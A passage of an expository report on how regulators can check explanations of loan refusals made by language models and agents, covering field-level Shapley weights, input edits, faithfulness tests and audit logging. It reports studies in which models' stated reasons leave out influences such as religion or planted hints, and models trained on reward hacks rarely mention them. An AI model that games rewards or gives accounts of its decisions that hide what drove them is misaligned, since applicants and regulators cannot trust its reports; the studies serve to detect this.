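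The exact sum covers only the last step, from the concepts to the output. To find out which words mattered, the analyst has to remove words from the input and see how the output changes. With an ordinary model, this can produce text unlike anything in its training data. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words, so an application with a masked word resembles its training text, which makes the test more trustworthy.

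Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which took roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train. The concept layer makes up 4 percent of the model's parameters. In their experiments with models of different sizes, the loss in performance from adding concepts did not grow with computing power, and larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

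These are the company's own results. They suggest that making a language model interpretable need not make it much less capable, at least at this size. They do not show that a concept labelled "late payment" responds only to late payments. A lender would have to test that on its own applications. The remainder also needs checking, because if the model inferred an applicant's ethnicity from their name and this information reached the output through the remainder, the list of concepts would not reveal it.

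## Answering the regulator when a language model decided

Suppose the lender replaces its boosted trees with a language model and gives it the refused applicant's file as text. The file has eight fields: name, address, income, debt-to-income ratio, card use, credit history, recent applications and a short letter from the applicant. The file and the lender's instructions total 500 tokens. The model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "decline" and 0.20 to "approve", and the lender refuses the application. The regulator again asks which information counted, what change would have altered the result, and whether the system used wrong or prohibited information.

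The analyst should first find out how the lender turned the probabilities into a decision. If the software always picks the more probable word, it should refuse this application every time. If it picks a word at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots often do, it would approve one in five identical applications. The refusal is then partly due to chance, which an explanation of the 0.80 probability leaves out.

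Four kinds of evidence concern the 0.80 itself: attention weights and circuits, weights for parts of the text, changes to the input, and the reasons the model states. Attention weights can't be used to answer any of the regulator's questions, because they show where an attention head read from, not how that information affected the decision. A circuit can identify components that pushed towards "decline", but defensible analyses often produce different circuits, and a component in a late layer is not a reason an applicant could dispute. The other three kinds refer to things in the application.

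### Shapley values on text

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that current explanation methods cannot satisfy financial regulators when the system is a language model. They examined six regulatory frameworks, including the EU AI Act and US rules. One of their arguments is that exact Shapley values would take too much computation. The four-feature scorecard requires only 16 sets of features, but 500 tokens would require 2⁵⁰⁰ sets, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, which is more than any computer could work through.

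A US refusal notice has to name factors such as "length of credit history", so the lender doesn't need a weight for every token. It can treat each field of the file as one input, and eight fields have only 2⁸ = 256 subsets.

This reply is largely right, but 256 is the number of sets, and the number of model runs can be much higher.

| Calculation for eight fields | Model runs |
|---|---|
| One reference applicant, one-word answers | 256 |
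| 100 reference applicants, one-word answers | 25,600 |
| 100 reference applicants, 50 runs each because the model writes reasoning first | 1,280,000 |

The extra runs in the last row are necessary because the final word depends on the reasoning text before it. That text can differ from run to run, so a single run no longer gives the overall probability of a refusal.

Sampling again reduces the number of runs needed. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, estimated weights for files with 21 fields using four random orders and five reference cases. Switching the fields one at a time produces 22 versions of the file, so by their count each explanation took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 runs. The exact calculation would have taken more than ten million. Four orders are very few, so a lender would have to check that its main reasons stay the same when it draws new orders.

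The computational argument therefore rules out exact weights for single tokens, but not estimated weights for fields. Grouping tokens into fields loses information, though. Suppose the credit history field reads "one missed payment, reported in error by the bank" and has a weight of +0.20 on the probability of "decline". The words "missed payment" may have added 0.30 and "reported in error" subtracted 0.10, or "missed payment" may have added 0.20 and "reported in error" nothing. A regulator looking for wrong information would want to know which happened, but the field's weight is the same in both cases. Similarly, a weight on the letter could come from what the applicant wrote about losing a job or from the spelling.

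How the input is divided into fields also affects the weights, as the choice of features can for a classical model. Suppose three fields mention the same missed payment, any one mention is enough for a refusal, and nothing else affects the decision. Each field then gets a third of the weight, but merging two of them raises the remaining field's share to half. A lender should therefore settle on its fields before it sees any results.

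Researchers have calculated such weights on real loans. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave LendingClub records with 21 fields to boosted trees and to three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and estimated weights for 250 loans. The length of the loan had an average weight of 0.023 in the boosted trees and at most 0.008 in the language models. A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in the trees and lowered it in all three language models. (The trees' direction looks odd, but the loan's grade probably already carried most of the information about risk.)

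These were small models, and they predicted repayment less well than the trees, scoring 0.61 to 0.67 against 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The comparison still matters to a lender that might run boosted trees alongside its language model and send out the trees' reasons, because those reasons could name the wrong fields, or name the right field but get the direction of its effect wrong.

### Changing one item in the file

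The analyst can find what would have changed the decision by editing the file and running the model again, which is the same counterfactual test used for a classical model. If a credit history of seven years instead of two lowers the probability of "decline" from 0.80 to 0.35, a lender that chooses the more probable of "approve" and "decline" would have approved the applicant.

Text makes it harder to test whether editing a file changes the decision. The edited file can contradict itself, for instance if the letter still mentions opening a first bank account two years ago. And if the model writes reasoning before it answers, its answer can vary between runs, so the analyst has to compare refusal rates over many runs. If the model refuses the original file in 40 of 50 runs and the edited one in 35 of 50, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates over 400 runs each would be fairly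 strong evidence that the edit affected the decision.

Editing can also uncover the use of prohibited information, but only if someone thinks of the right edit. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* and tried it on seven language models. A separate model read 30 applications and suggested characteristics that might affect a decision. The software then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one characteristic, and counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. Equal numbers of flips in both directions suggest random variation, so the test checks for an imbalance. Because the software tested many characteristics, it applied a stricter standard of evidence to each one to limit false alarms.

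One test used two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic loan applications, differing only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. In one pair, the model rejected one version with the explanation that the debt-to-income ratio was the problem, and approved the other with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A regulator who received only the rejection would have read a sensible reason.

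When the decision flipped, only 12.4 percent of the model's responses cited religion as a reason. The model may have left out religion's influence somewhat less often than this implies, because it answered each version only once, and some flips may have been due to chance rather than religion. The imbalance over 2,500 applications also does not show that religion decided any particular refusal. To find out, the analyst would have to run that applicant's file many times with and without the sentence.

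### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A language model will write reasons for a refusal if the lender asks for them, and an applicant can read them without help. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method for checking whether such reasons match what influenced the answer:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the input, such as a job candidate's age, and plausible alternatives for each.
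2. It rewrites the input with one concept changed or removed and leaves everything else alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answer each time. The effect of a concept is how far the answers shift.
4. The second model counts how often the explanations, for the original and the edited versions, cite the concept as an influence.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the citation rates. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and around 0 if there is no relation.

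To measure the shift, Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all possible answers of

p′ × ln(p′ / p)

where p is the answer's share before the edit and p′ its share afterwards. Suppose the model refuses the original credit file in 80 percent of runs, and a longer credit history reduces this to 50 percent. The effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. The table adds two more concepts.

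| Concept changed | Refusals after the change | Effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 50% | 0.22 | 90% |
| Name | 60% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Income | 80% | 0 | 80% |

The correlation is only 0.14. The explanations are right about credit history, but they leave out the name, which affected the decisions, and cite income, which did not. The effect has no sign, so it does not show whether a factor made refusal more or less likely, and the analyst should also report the refusal rates.

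Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The ranking of the models means little because, with so few questions, the margins of error are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on social bias). The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but none of the explanations cited it. All of them cited the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

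A model's explanation can omit influences other than prejudice. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the question left out the men's wealth, the model often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions someone's social identity. In a lending system, a similar effect might send some applicants to manual review for a reason that the model never states.

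The method depends on the second model's edits, which sometimes contain errors. It can also fail when concepts are closely connected, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. All three tested models date from 2024 or earlier.

In a simpler comparison on financial data, AlMarri and colleagues asked four small language models whether each field would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the answers with the fields' Shapley values. The best model's answers matched for 57 percent of the fields and the worst model's for 29 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. This is weak evidence about the reasons given for a refusal, because the questions were about each field in general, not about a particular case. Some of the models also predicted the outcomes hardly better than chance.

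A lender can also get different explanations for the same answer. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, had two small Llama models explain each of their answers five times. They compared the input words that most influenced the answer with those that most influenced the explanation. On one set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Some words affect how an explanation is phrased without being reasons for the answer, so low correlations are not surprising. The gap between the best and worst explanations is more useful, because it gives a regulator reason to ask whether the lender stored the explanation at the time of the decision or generated several afterwards and picked one.

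### Where "1 in 426" and "under 2 percent" come from

Guo and colleagues support their case against stated reasons with two figures. In controlled experiments, only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the feature that had biased it. When models learned to exploit reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score in training), they mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

The figure of 1 in 426 almost certainly comes from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that the cues changed the models' answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning. The models they tested are now more than three years old.

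*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) attributes the figure of under 2 percent to a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. It applies to models that had learned during training to rely on hints because this earned a reward. In the same study's ordinary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The figure of under 2 percent therefore probably does not describe a lender's model that was not rewarded for relying on hints.

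Young repeated the ordinary tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six types of hint, a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of its influenced cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 percent, the highest. Young found that model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did.

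These rates are far above 1 in 426, but even the best model left out the hint in about one case in ten. The rates are also approximate. In other work on the same cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, reports that an acknowledgement hardly ever appears only in the answer. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because final answers are often short and a keyword search counts any mention of the hint. Either way, a lender that stores only the final answer discards the text more likely to mention the influence.

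Planted hints in exam questions are easy to notice and mention. A name or a sentence about religion in a loan application is a subtler influence, so the 12.4 percent that Arcuschin and colleagues measured is more relevant to a regulator. However, that figure comes from one characteristic and one model, and neither study covers the leading closed models of late 2026.

### The evidence side by side

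The table compares feature weights for a classical model with the evidence available for a language model.

| Evidence | What it identifies | Direction and size? | Predicts the effect of a change? | Repeatable? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights, classical model | Features that moved the score away from the reference | Both | Only if the features do not interact | Yes, with the same reference and settings | Applicants, once the lender has put them into words |
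| Attention weights | Positions that a head read from | Size of the share only | No | Yes, with the same text and model | Specialists |
| Circuits | Components that affected the output | Both, for components | Only for the components tested | Often not, if analysts make different choices | Specialists |
| Weights for fields of text | Fields that moved the probability of refusal | Both | Not if fields interact | Roughly, with enough runs | Applicants, once the lender has put them into words |
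| Changes to the input | Whether one particular edit alters the decision | Both, for that edit | Yes, by measuring it | Yes, with enough runs | Anyone |
| Stated reasons | Whatever the model wrote | Often direction, rarely size | Not reliably | The reasons can differ between runs | Anyone |

Weights for input fields are the closest equivalent to feature weights, and like them, they don't show how a change to the input would affect the decision. Editing the input and rerunning the model does show this. The model's stated reasons are the easiest evidence to read, but they also most need checking against other evidence.

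Guo and colleagues' "cannot" is therefore too strong for a US refusal notice. A lender that gives its language model a fixed set of fields can estimate how much each field weighed in the decision, confirm the main fields by editing the file, and name them as the principal reasons. It would have to test this process as thoroughly as a lender using boosted trees would test its own, at a higher cost per applicant. If the file includes free text such as the letter, "information in your letter" would hardly be a specific reason, and the lender would have to edit passages within the letter to find one.

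The claim is stronger against lenders that copy the model's stated reasons into the notice. It may also hold under EU law, which requires an explanation of the procedure and principles the system actually applied. Weights and edits describe what the model did with one file, and it is unclear whether a court would accept them as an account of the procedure.

The scale of the problem is less certain than Guo and colleagues suggest. They point out that 72 percent of UK financial firms use AI, but this figure does not show how many use a language model to make credit decisions.

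### When an agent takes several steps

A lender could also hand the application to an agent, which might tidy up the form, retrieve the applicant's credit file, draft a greeting and record the decision. If the application is refused, the regulator may want to know which step caused that. The agent may, for example, have retrieved the wrong person's file.

Mahale used an artificial chain to show how effects can cancel out. It has four steps and fits the credit example. The retrieval is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It determines half of the outcome directly and half through the recording step, which copies it nine times in ten. Tidying the form and drafting the greeting have no effect. In the run to be explained, the retrieval and the recording step are both 1, so the outcome is 1, which could stand for a refusal.

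To measure a step's effect, the analyst reruns it many times and compares the average outcome with the original one. The result depends on whether the later steps make new random choices or reuse the random numbers from the original run.

| Step | Effect if later steps choose afresh | Effect if later steps reuse their random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the form | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieving the credit file | −0.50 | −0.50 |
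| Drafting the greeting | −0.05 | 0 |
| Recording the decision | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If later steps draw new random numbers, rerunning the step that tidies the form also leads to a new retrieval, so tidying appears to matter as much as retrieval. Reusing the random numbers removes this false effect.

Analysts also need a rule for choosing which step to blame. Under one published rule, they blame the last step that still clearly changes the outcome when it is rerun and later choices are made afresh. In Mahale's 60 trials, this was always the recording step. Under another rule, they blame the step with the largest effect when the random numbers stay the same. This was the retrieval in 52 of the trials, so the rules disagreed in those 52. Mahale considers both rules defensible because they answer different questions. The outcome became final at the recording step, but the retrieval's own result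 made the difference. A regulator looking for a mistaken credit file needs the second rule and should ask the lender which one it used.

Both rules can miss the effect of a step that always does the same thing. If the recording step copied the retrieval every time, rerunning it would never change the outcome, and its measured effect would be zero. The same is true of a knockout rule that ended the application. To find its effect, the analyst has to switch the rule off or change its input.

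The chain is much simpler than a real lending system. Mahale designed an experiment to compare lenders' usual logs with measured effects but had no live system to run it on, so this work doesn't show how often such logs would be misleading.

### What a rerun requires

The inputs, model version and cut-off that a lender should keep for any automated decision are not enough to rerun an agent's decision and change one step. Based on Mahale's specification, the lender would also need:

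- **The sequence of steps**, with the full input and output of each one and a note of which earlier output it used.
- **The rule that turned the last output into a decision.** Mahale wants this rule to work without another call to a model, because random variation in that call would get mixed up with the effect under investigation.
- **A key for every random choice**, from which the software can regenerate the same random number. The key should depend only on the run, the step and the repetition. If the software simply takes the next number in a sequence, one extra choice in the edited run shifts all the later numbers.
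- **The probabilities at each choice.** For a one-word decision these are easy to store, but for a long reasoning text they take up more space than anything else on the list. Without them a rerun is still possible, but the estimated effects are less precise.
- **The software and hardware that ran the model**, including the settings for processing several requests together.
- **The outside data that each tool read**, and the time at which it read them.
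- **A list of tools that are unsafe to run again.** A second bureau check might leave another inquiry on the applicant's credit file.

Recording the software and hardware is useful even when a model's randomness is switched off, because its output can still vary. Mahale cites a 2025 experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt without random choices produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged because servers process requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changes the calculations. This is unlikely to change a one-word decision when one answer is much more probable than the others, but a model that first writes 200 tokens of reasoning could reach a different decision.

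The lender has to build in the random keys before the agent makes its first decision, because nobody can reconstruct them later. The AI Act may not require this, even once the deferred logging duty applies. According to Mahale, the Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, so for credit scoring the system's provider chooses the level of detail. The Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. Banks instead keep logs under the record-keeping rules of financial services law. Each company is responsible only for logs under its own control. If the lender, the credit bureau and the model's supplier each hold part of the record, a regulator may have to collect all three parts, and can match them only if each part carries the same identifier for the application.

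## Limits common to both kinds of explanation

With complete records, an analyst can rerun a refusal and find out what the system did with the application, but this does not establish whether the lender was entitled to refuse on that basis (question 4).

If the analyst corrects the spelling mistakes in the applicant's letter and the language model's probability of "decline" falls from 0.80 to 0.45, then spelling decided the case. To defend the refusal, the lender would have to show that people who misspell words default more often, that spelling is not a proxy for national origin, and that the law lets lenders consider spelling. The model contains no evidence for any of this. The scorecard has the same limit, because a weight of −35 shows how many points this applicant lost for a short credit history but not whether the applicant should have lost that many.

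### Explanation and justification

Górski (August 2026) argues that refused applicants need a justification rather than a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a result, and the context of justification, which is the reasons they can give for it. Intuition or bias may have influenced a judge, but the parties receive a judgment that argues from the facts and the law, and nobody expects a record of the judge's brain activity. In his view, feature weights are closer to that record than to the judgment. He calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a bank sends them to an applicant, because the bank complies on paper but gives the applicant nothing to act on.

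Górski would require the lender to set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that leads from them to the refusal. Pointing to a score would not be enough. A Polish court that consults an expert cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert has decided, and Górski would apply the same standard to a bank that buys a credit score from an outside provider.

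He relies partly on research, including his own, in which lawyers saw texts with marks on the passages that had most influenced an AI system's classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the marks. Their uncertainty is a good reason not to send applicants marked text, but it doesn't show whether the marks were accurate.

EU law gives Górski some support. Under Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, member states must give consumers the right to an explanation from the lender whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The processing does not have to be fully automated, so the right applies even if a human reviews the assessment, whereas human review may remove the right under the GDPR. The explanation must cover the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic, which Górski takes to mean more than a technical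 account. He also concludes that the directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring.

Reasons can be judged against the same article, which requires an assessment to rest on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The refusal in the example would probably fail this test, because a spelling mistake is not a financial circumstance.

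The main problem with asking only for a justification is that nobody can check it without knowing what the system used. The lender could defend the refusal by citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 45 percent. The ratio is correct, and the law allows lenders to consider it. But the spelling in the applicant's letter made the difference, and people with the same ratio and fewer spelling mistakes got their cards. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, make the general point that an explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.

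Language models make this problem worse because they can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision. Górski suggests that they could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to support the result. These rules could confirm that the ratio is 45 percent, but not that it affected the decision. The draft would be only as reliable as the technical explanation behind it, so his proposal depends on the kind of evidence he considers inadequate for applicants.

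Górski's comparison with judges also counts against his argument, because an analyst can rerun a model with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes. Nobody can rerun a trial this way, so a judge's written reasons are often the best evidence there is. Górski argues convincingly about what the applicant should receive, but a regulator also needs the technical explanation to find out which reason the lender has to justify.

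Once the regulator knows the reason for a decision, the evidence for or against it comes from the lender's files and from other borrowers' repayment records. The car lenders that the CFPB examined had little such evidence. They kept any input that seemed to make the model more accurate, and did not have to measure how much it added. They had no clear business reasons on file even for the inputs they had found most predictive of prohibited characteristics. Examiners told them to review how each input relates to creditworthiness before using it.

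A lender that uses a language model cannot review the model's inputs one by one in advance, because an applicant's letter could contain anything. The lender can leave the letter out of the file, or it can find which details of the text affect decisions and look for evidence on whether those details are related to repayment.

### Patterns across many applicants

A refusal can have an accurate explanation and a plausible reason and still be part of a discriminatory pattern. CFPB examiners found such patterns at credit card lenders by statistically analyzing who got cards and on what terms. Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often than white applicants and got worse pricing. The analysis suggested that some of the difference was due to how the lenders had developed or used their scoring models.

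The examiners then checked whether the lenders could have avoided these disparities. For most of the models, open-source software produced alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well. An explanation of a refusal cannot show whether such alternatives exist, because it describes only the model the lender used.

The CFPB told the lenders to document the business need each model serves and to set a benchmark for judging whether the model meets it. If the need is to predict default accurately, the lender has to record how accurate the alternatives were and why it chose its model. The CFPB did not publish the size of the disparities or the lenders' names. It has since removed the effects test from Regulation B, so it has less reason to repeat such examinations.

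A regulator can also use statistics to clear a lender. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Others reported similar experiences, and the New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes separate reviews of individual complaints and of the whole pool of applicants.

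At the regulator's request, the bank explained its decisions on the people who had complained of discrimination. It named the factors in each case, including credit score, income, debts and missed payments. Many complainants assumed that couples who share their finances are entitled to the same terms, but the spouses' credit records differed, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy, and the regulator found no unlawful factor among the reasons.

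These explanations could not have settled whether the bank discriminated. A bank that held women to stricter standards on income or missed payments could have cited those same factors. The regulator therefore ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants to estimate how sex related to the outcome, holding other factors constant. The regulator found no violation of fair lending law, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

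"Equivalent credit characteristics" is an important qualification. Suppose a lender receives these applications:

| Applicants | Approved with a long credit history | Approved with a short credit history | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 women | 80 of 100 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 180 (60%) |
| 300 men | 160 of 200 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 210 (70%) |

Approval rates for women and men differ by 10 percentage points, but a regression that holds length of history constant shows no difference. Both results are correct. A regulator concerned with unequal effects would then ask whether the lender needs to rely so heavily on length of history, and would have to look at alternative models to find out.

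The New York State Department of Financial Services does not list the factors its regression held constant, but it warns that lawful factors such as income and credit history often reflect past discrimination.

The number of applicants matters too. If a lender approves 60 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men, the gap could easily be due to chance. The same rates among 1,000 women and 1,000 men would be strong evidence of a real difference. With 200,000 of each, an analyst could detect a gap of about 0.3 percentage points.

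This analysis needs only the decisions and the applicants' characteristics, so it works the same way when a language model decides. The regulator can also send a language model pairs of invented applications that differ only in a characteristic such as religion. Arcuschin and colleagues did this and found a difference of 3.7 percentage points by religion. Such pairs are less useful with a classical model, which gives both versions the same score if religion is not among its features. Because the applicants are invented, the result may not match how often the model treats real people differently, which depends on what their applications contain.

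### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose two models predict default equally well. One takes off 60 points for high card use and 20 for a short credit history, and the other takes off 20 for high card use and 60 for a short history. If most people with one of these faults also have the other, the models make nearly the same decisions. An applicant with both loses 80 points in either model, but a faithful explanation would give card use as the main reason for refusal in the first model and short history in the second.

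In the March 2026 preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. On each of 24 public datasets, including two on credit applications, Thackshanaramana trained four models based on decision trees and one logistic regression, a linear model, and repeated this with three random seeds. The comparison covered only the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, on average 68.3 percent. For each of these cases, Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP values for every model and compared the feature rankings of each pair of models.

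This produced 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4 percent of them, the rank correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In a related analysis of the top three features, which are the ones most likely to appear in a refusal notice, 76.8 percent of pairs differed on at least one feature and 8.0 percent had none in common.

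There are several reasons to treat the exact figures with caution:

- Two models "agreed" if they predicted the same class. One might have put the probability of default at 51 percent and the other at 99 percent.
- The logistic regression was correct in 79.2 percent of cases on average, against 81.8 to 82.7 percent for the tree-based models. A lender might not regard them as equally accurate.
- The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between these methods, for example in the reference they use.
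- The rate of substantial disagreement between tree-based and linear models was 40.1, 55.6 or 61.9 percent, depending on the experiment.

The figure of 61.9 percent comes from the experiment that Thackshanaramana considers central. Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and a logistic regression on identical data from 20 datasets. As a control, Thackshanaramana also trained XGBoost twice with different seeds. The two rankings matched perfectly every time, which led Thackshanaramana to conclude that the type of model accounts for the whole difference. But XGBoost makes no random choices during training with its default settings, so the control probably compared two identical models. In the larger study, agreement between the rankings from three boosted-tree programs was about 0.71 to 0.73, a more realistic figure for two separate models of the same type.

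Other experiments support the basic finding. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual changes that would have reversed a boosted-tree model's decision also reversed a logistic regression's. Advice on how to get approved may therefore be useless at another lender, or at the same lender after it replaces its model.

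The existence of another model does not make the original reasons false, but those reasons describe how one model uses the data. They do not establish what makes this applicant a bad risk. The lender's choice of model also determines which reasons its applicants receive.

To find out how much depends on that choice, the lender can train a few alternatives on the same records and compare their reasons. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of models that agree on the decision. When the average over four models was above 0.7, the explanation from a fifth model agreed with them 89.2 percent of the time. When it was below 0.5, the figure was 34.1 percent. The thresholds come from the same datasets as the test, so they are a rough guide. Thackshanaramana would send cases below 0.5 to a human reviewer instead of giving the person any model's explanation. Regulation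 B requires a US lender to give the reasons it actually used, so the lender could not withhold them because other models would have disagreed.

No comparable result seems to exist for language models. Thackshanaramana suspects that the finding extends to them but has not tested this. The 73.2 percent disagreement between circuits came from different analyses of a single model. AlMarri and colleagues found that language models and boosted trees weighted loan features differently, but the trees predicted repayment better, and the comparison included loans on which the models disagreed.

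A lender could run a small version of the study. It would reword its instructions without changing their meaning, keep the applications that get the same decision under both versions, and compare the fields' weights. It would also have to repeat each calculation several times to allow for sampling error.

### When the explanation comes from the lender

The lender under investigation usually produces the explanation itself. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. A lender knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

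A lender can choose which explanation to give without saying anything false. It chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference and the model itself, and it may have several defensible options for each. The choice is even wider with counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. A lender that uses a language model can also choose how to divide the file into fields and which version of the stated reasons to keep.

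Researchers have also produced explanations that mislead people about what a model does.

An applicant who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is true. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to being turned away from a club by a bouncer, who may give any reason he likes. They prove that a single explanation is not enough to check the reason given when the user can reach the model only over a network. Intuitively, there is always some rule under which the stated reason would have led to the same refusal. If the lender says it refuses everyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 40 percent, and the applicant's ratio is 45 percent, the explanation is consistent with the refusal whether or not the lender used that rule.

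Comparing answers can reveal contradictions. If the same lender approved someone with a ratio of 48 percent, it does not refuse everyone above 40 percent. Suppose one in every 1,000 pairs of answers contains such a contradiction, and the pairs are independent. Ten applicants who compare their answers have 45 pairs and about a 4 percent chance of finding a contradiction. A regulator with 100 answers has 4,950 pairs and about a 99 percent chance.

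Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object in *ExpProof* that such checks put the whole burden of proof on customers, who cannot collect enough answers on their own. This is less of a problem for a regulator. But a lender's answers may be consistent with each other and still be false.

### Ways of checking the lender's explanation

A regulator has four main ways of checking an explanation that it receives from a lender.

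| Check | What it can establish | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own test cases | How the system responds to chosen applications | Many model runs, especially with a language model | Whether the same system made the original decision |
| Direct access to the model, code and training data | Whether the lender calculated the explanation correctly, and what other settings would have given | Expert staff, time and protection of trade secrets | Which of several defensible explanations is best |
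| A sealed model version | Whether the lender has changed the model since sealing it | Little computing, but the lender must act before the decision | Whether the explanation is accurate |
| A cryptographic proof | Whether the stated method and the sealed model produced the explanation | Up to 1.5 minutes of computing per explanation in tests on neural networks | Whether the method is faithful and the inputs are correct |

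A regulator can create test cases by inventing applicants and asking the lender's system for a decision and an explanation for each. It can then change the factor cited in an explanation to see whether the decision changes, or compare approval rates between groups. Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator who can do this should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly.

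This is good advice for a regulator who suspects discrimination, but it is too strong when the complaint is about the refusal notice. US law requires accurate reasons, so a false reason is a violation even if the model is otherwise fair. The regulator can establish such a violation only by comparing the lender's explanation with what the model does.

The regulator should also rerun some past applications to check that the system it is examining is the one that made the decisions on file. For a classical model, one run per application is enough. If a language model's answers vary, the regulator has to run each application many times and compare refusal rates. At 50 runs each, 1,000 applications would take 50,000 runs.

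A regulator with direct access can also inspect the code, repeat the explanation with other settings and retrain the model. Górski notes that Article 74(13) of the AI Act allows market surveillance authorities to see source code. But Bordt and colleagues point out that even full access does not reveal a single correct explanation, and that an examiner would struggle to argue against a lender's choice of model if the model predicts well. They expect most of these difficulties to disappear with models that people can read directly, although they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

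A language model's instructions, settings and logs may be more useful to the regulator than its parameters, which only specialists can analyse. A lender that rents the model from a supplier may not have the parameters.

Test cases and direct access both depend on the lender providing the right model. A seal, which cryptographers call a commitment, helps the regulator check this. The lender calculates a short string from the model's parameters and deposits it with the regulator. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the lender cannot find a second model that produces the same string. If the lender later hands over its model, the regulator recalculates the string and compares it with the deposited one.

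A seal made after the complaint is of little use, because the lender could already have changed the model. The lender also needs a new seal each time it retrains the model. The seal should also cover the cut-off and the knockout rules or, for a language model, the instructions and settings. Otherwise, the lender could change the decisions without changing the sealed parameters.

Yadav and colleagues combine a seal with a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The lender proves that LIME, run with the stated settings on the sealed model, gives this explanation for this application. The applicant can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters, but the model's general design must be public.

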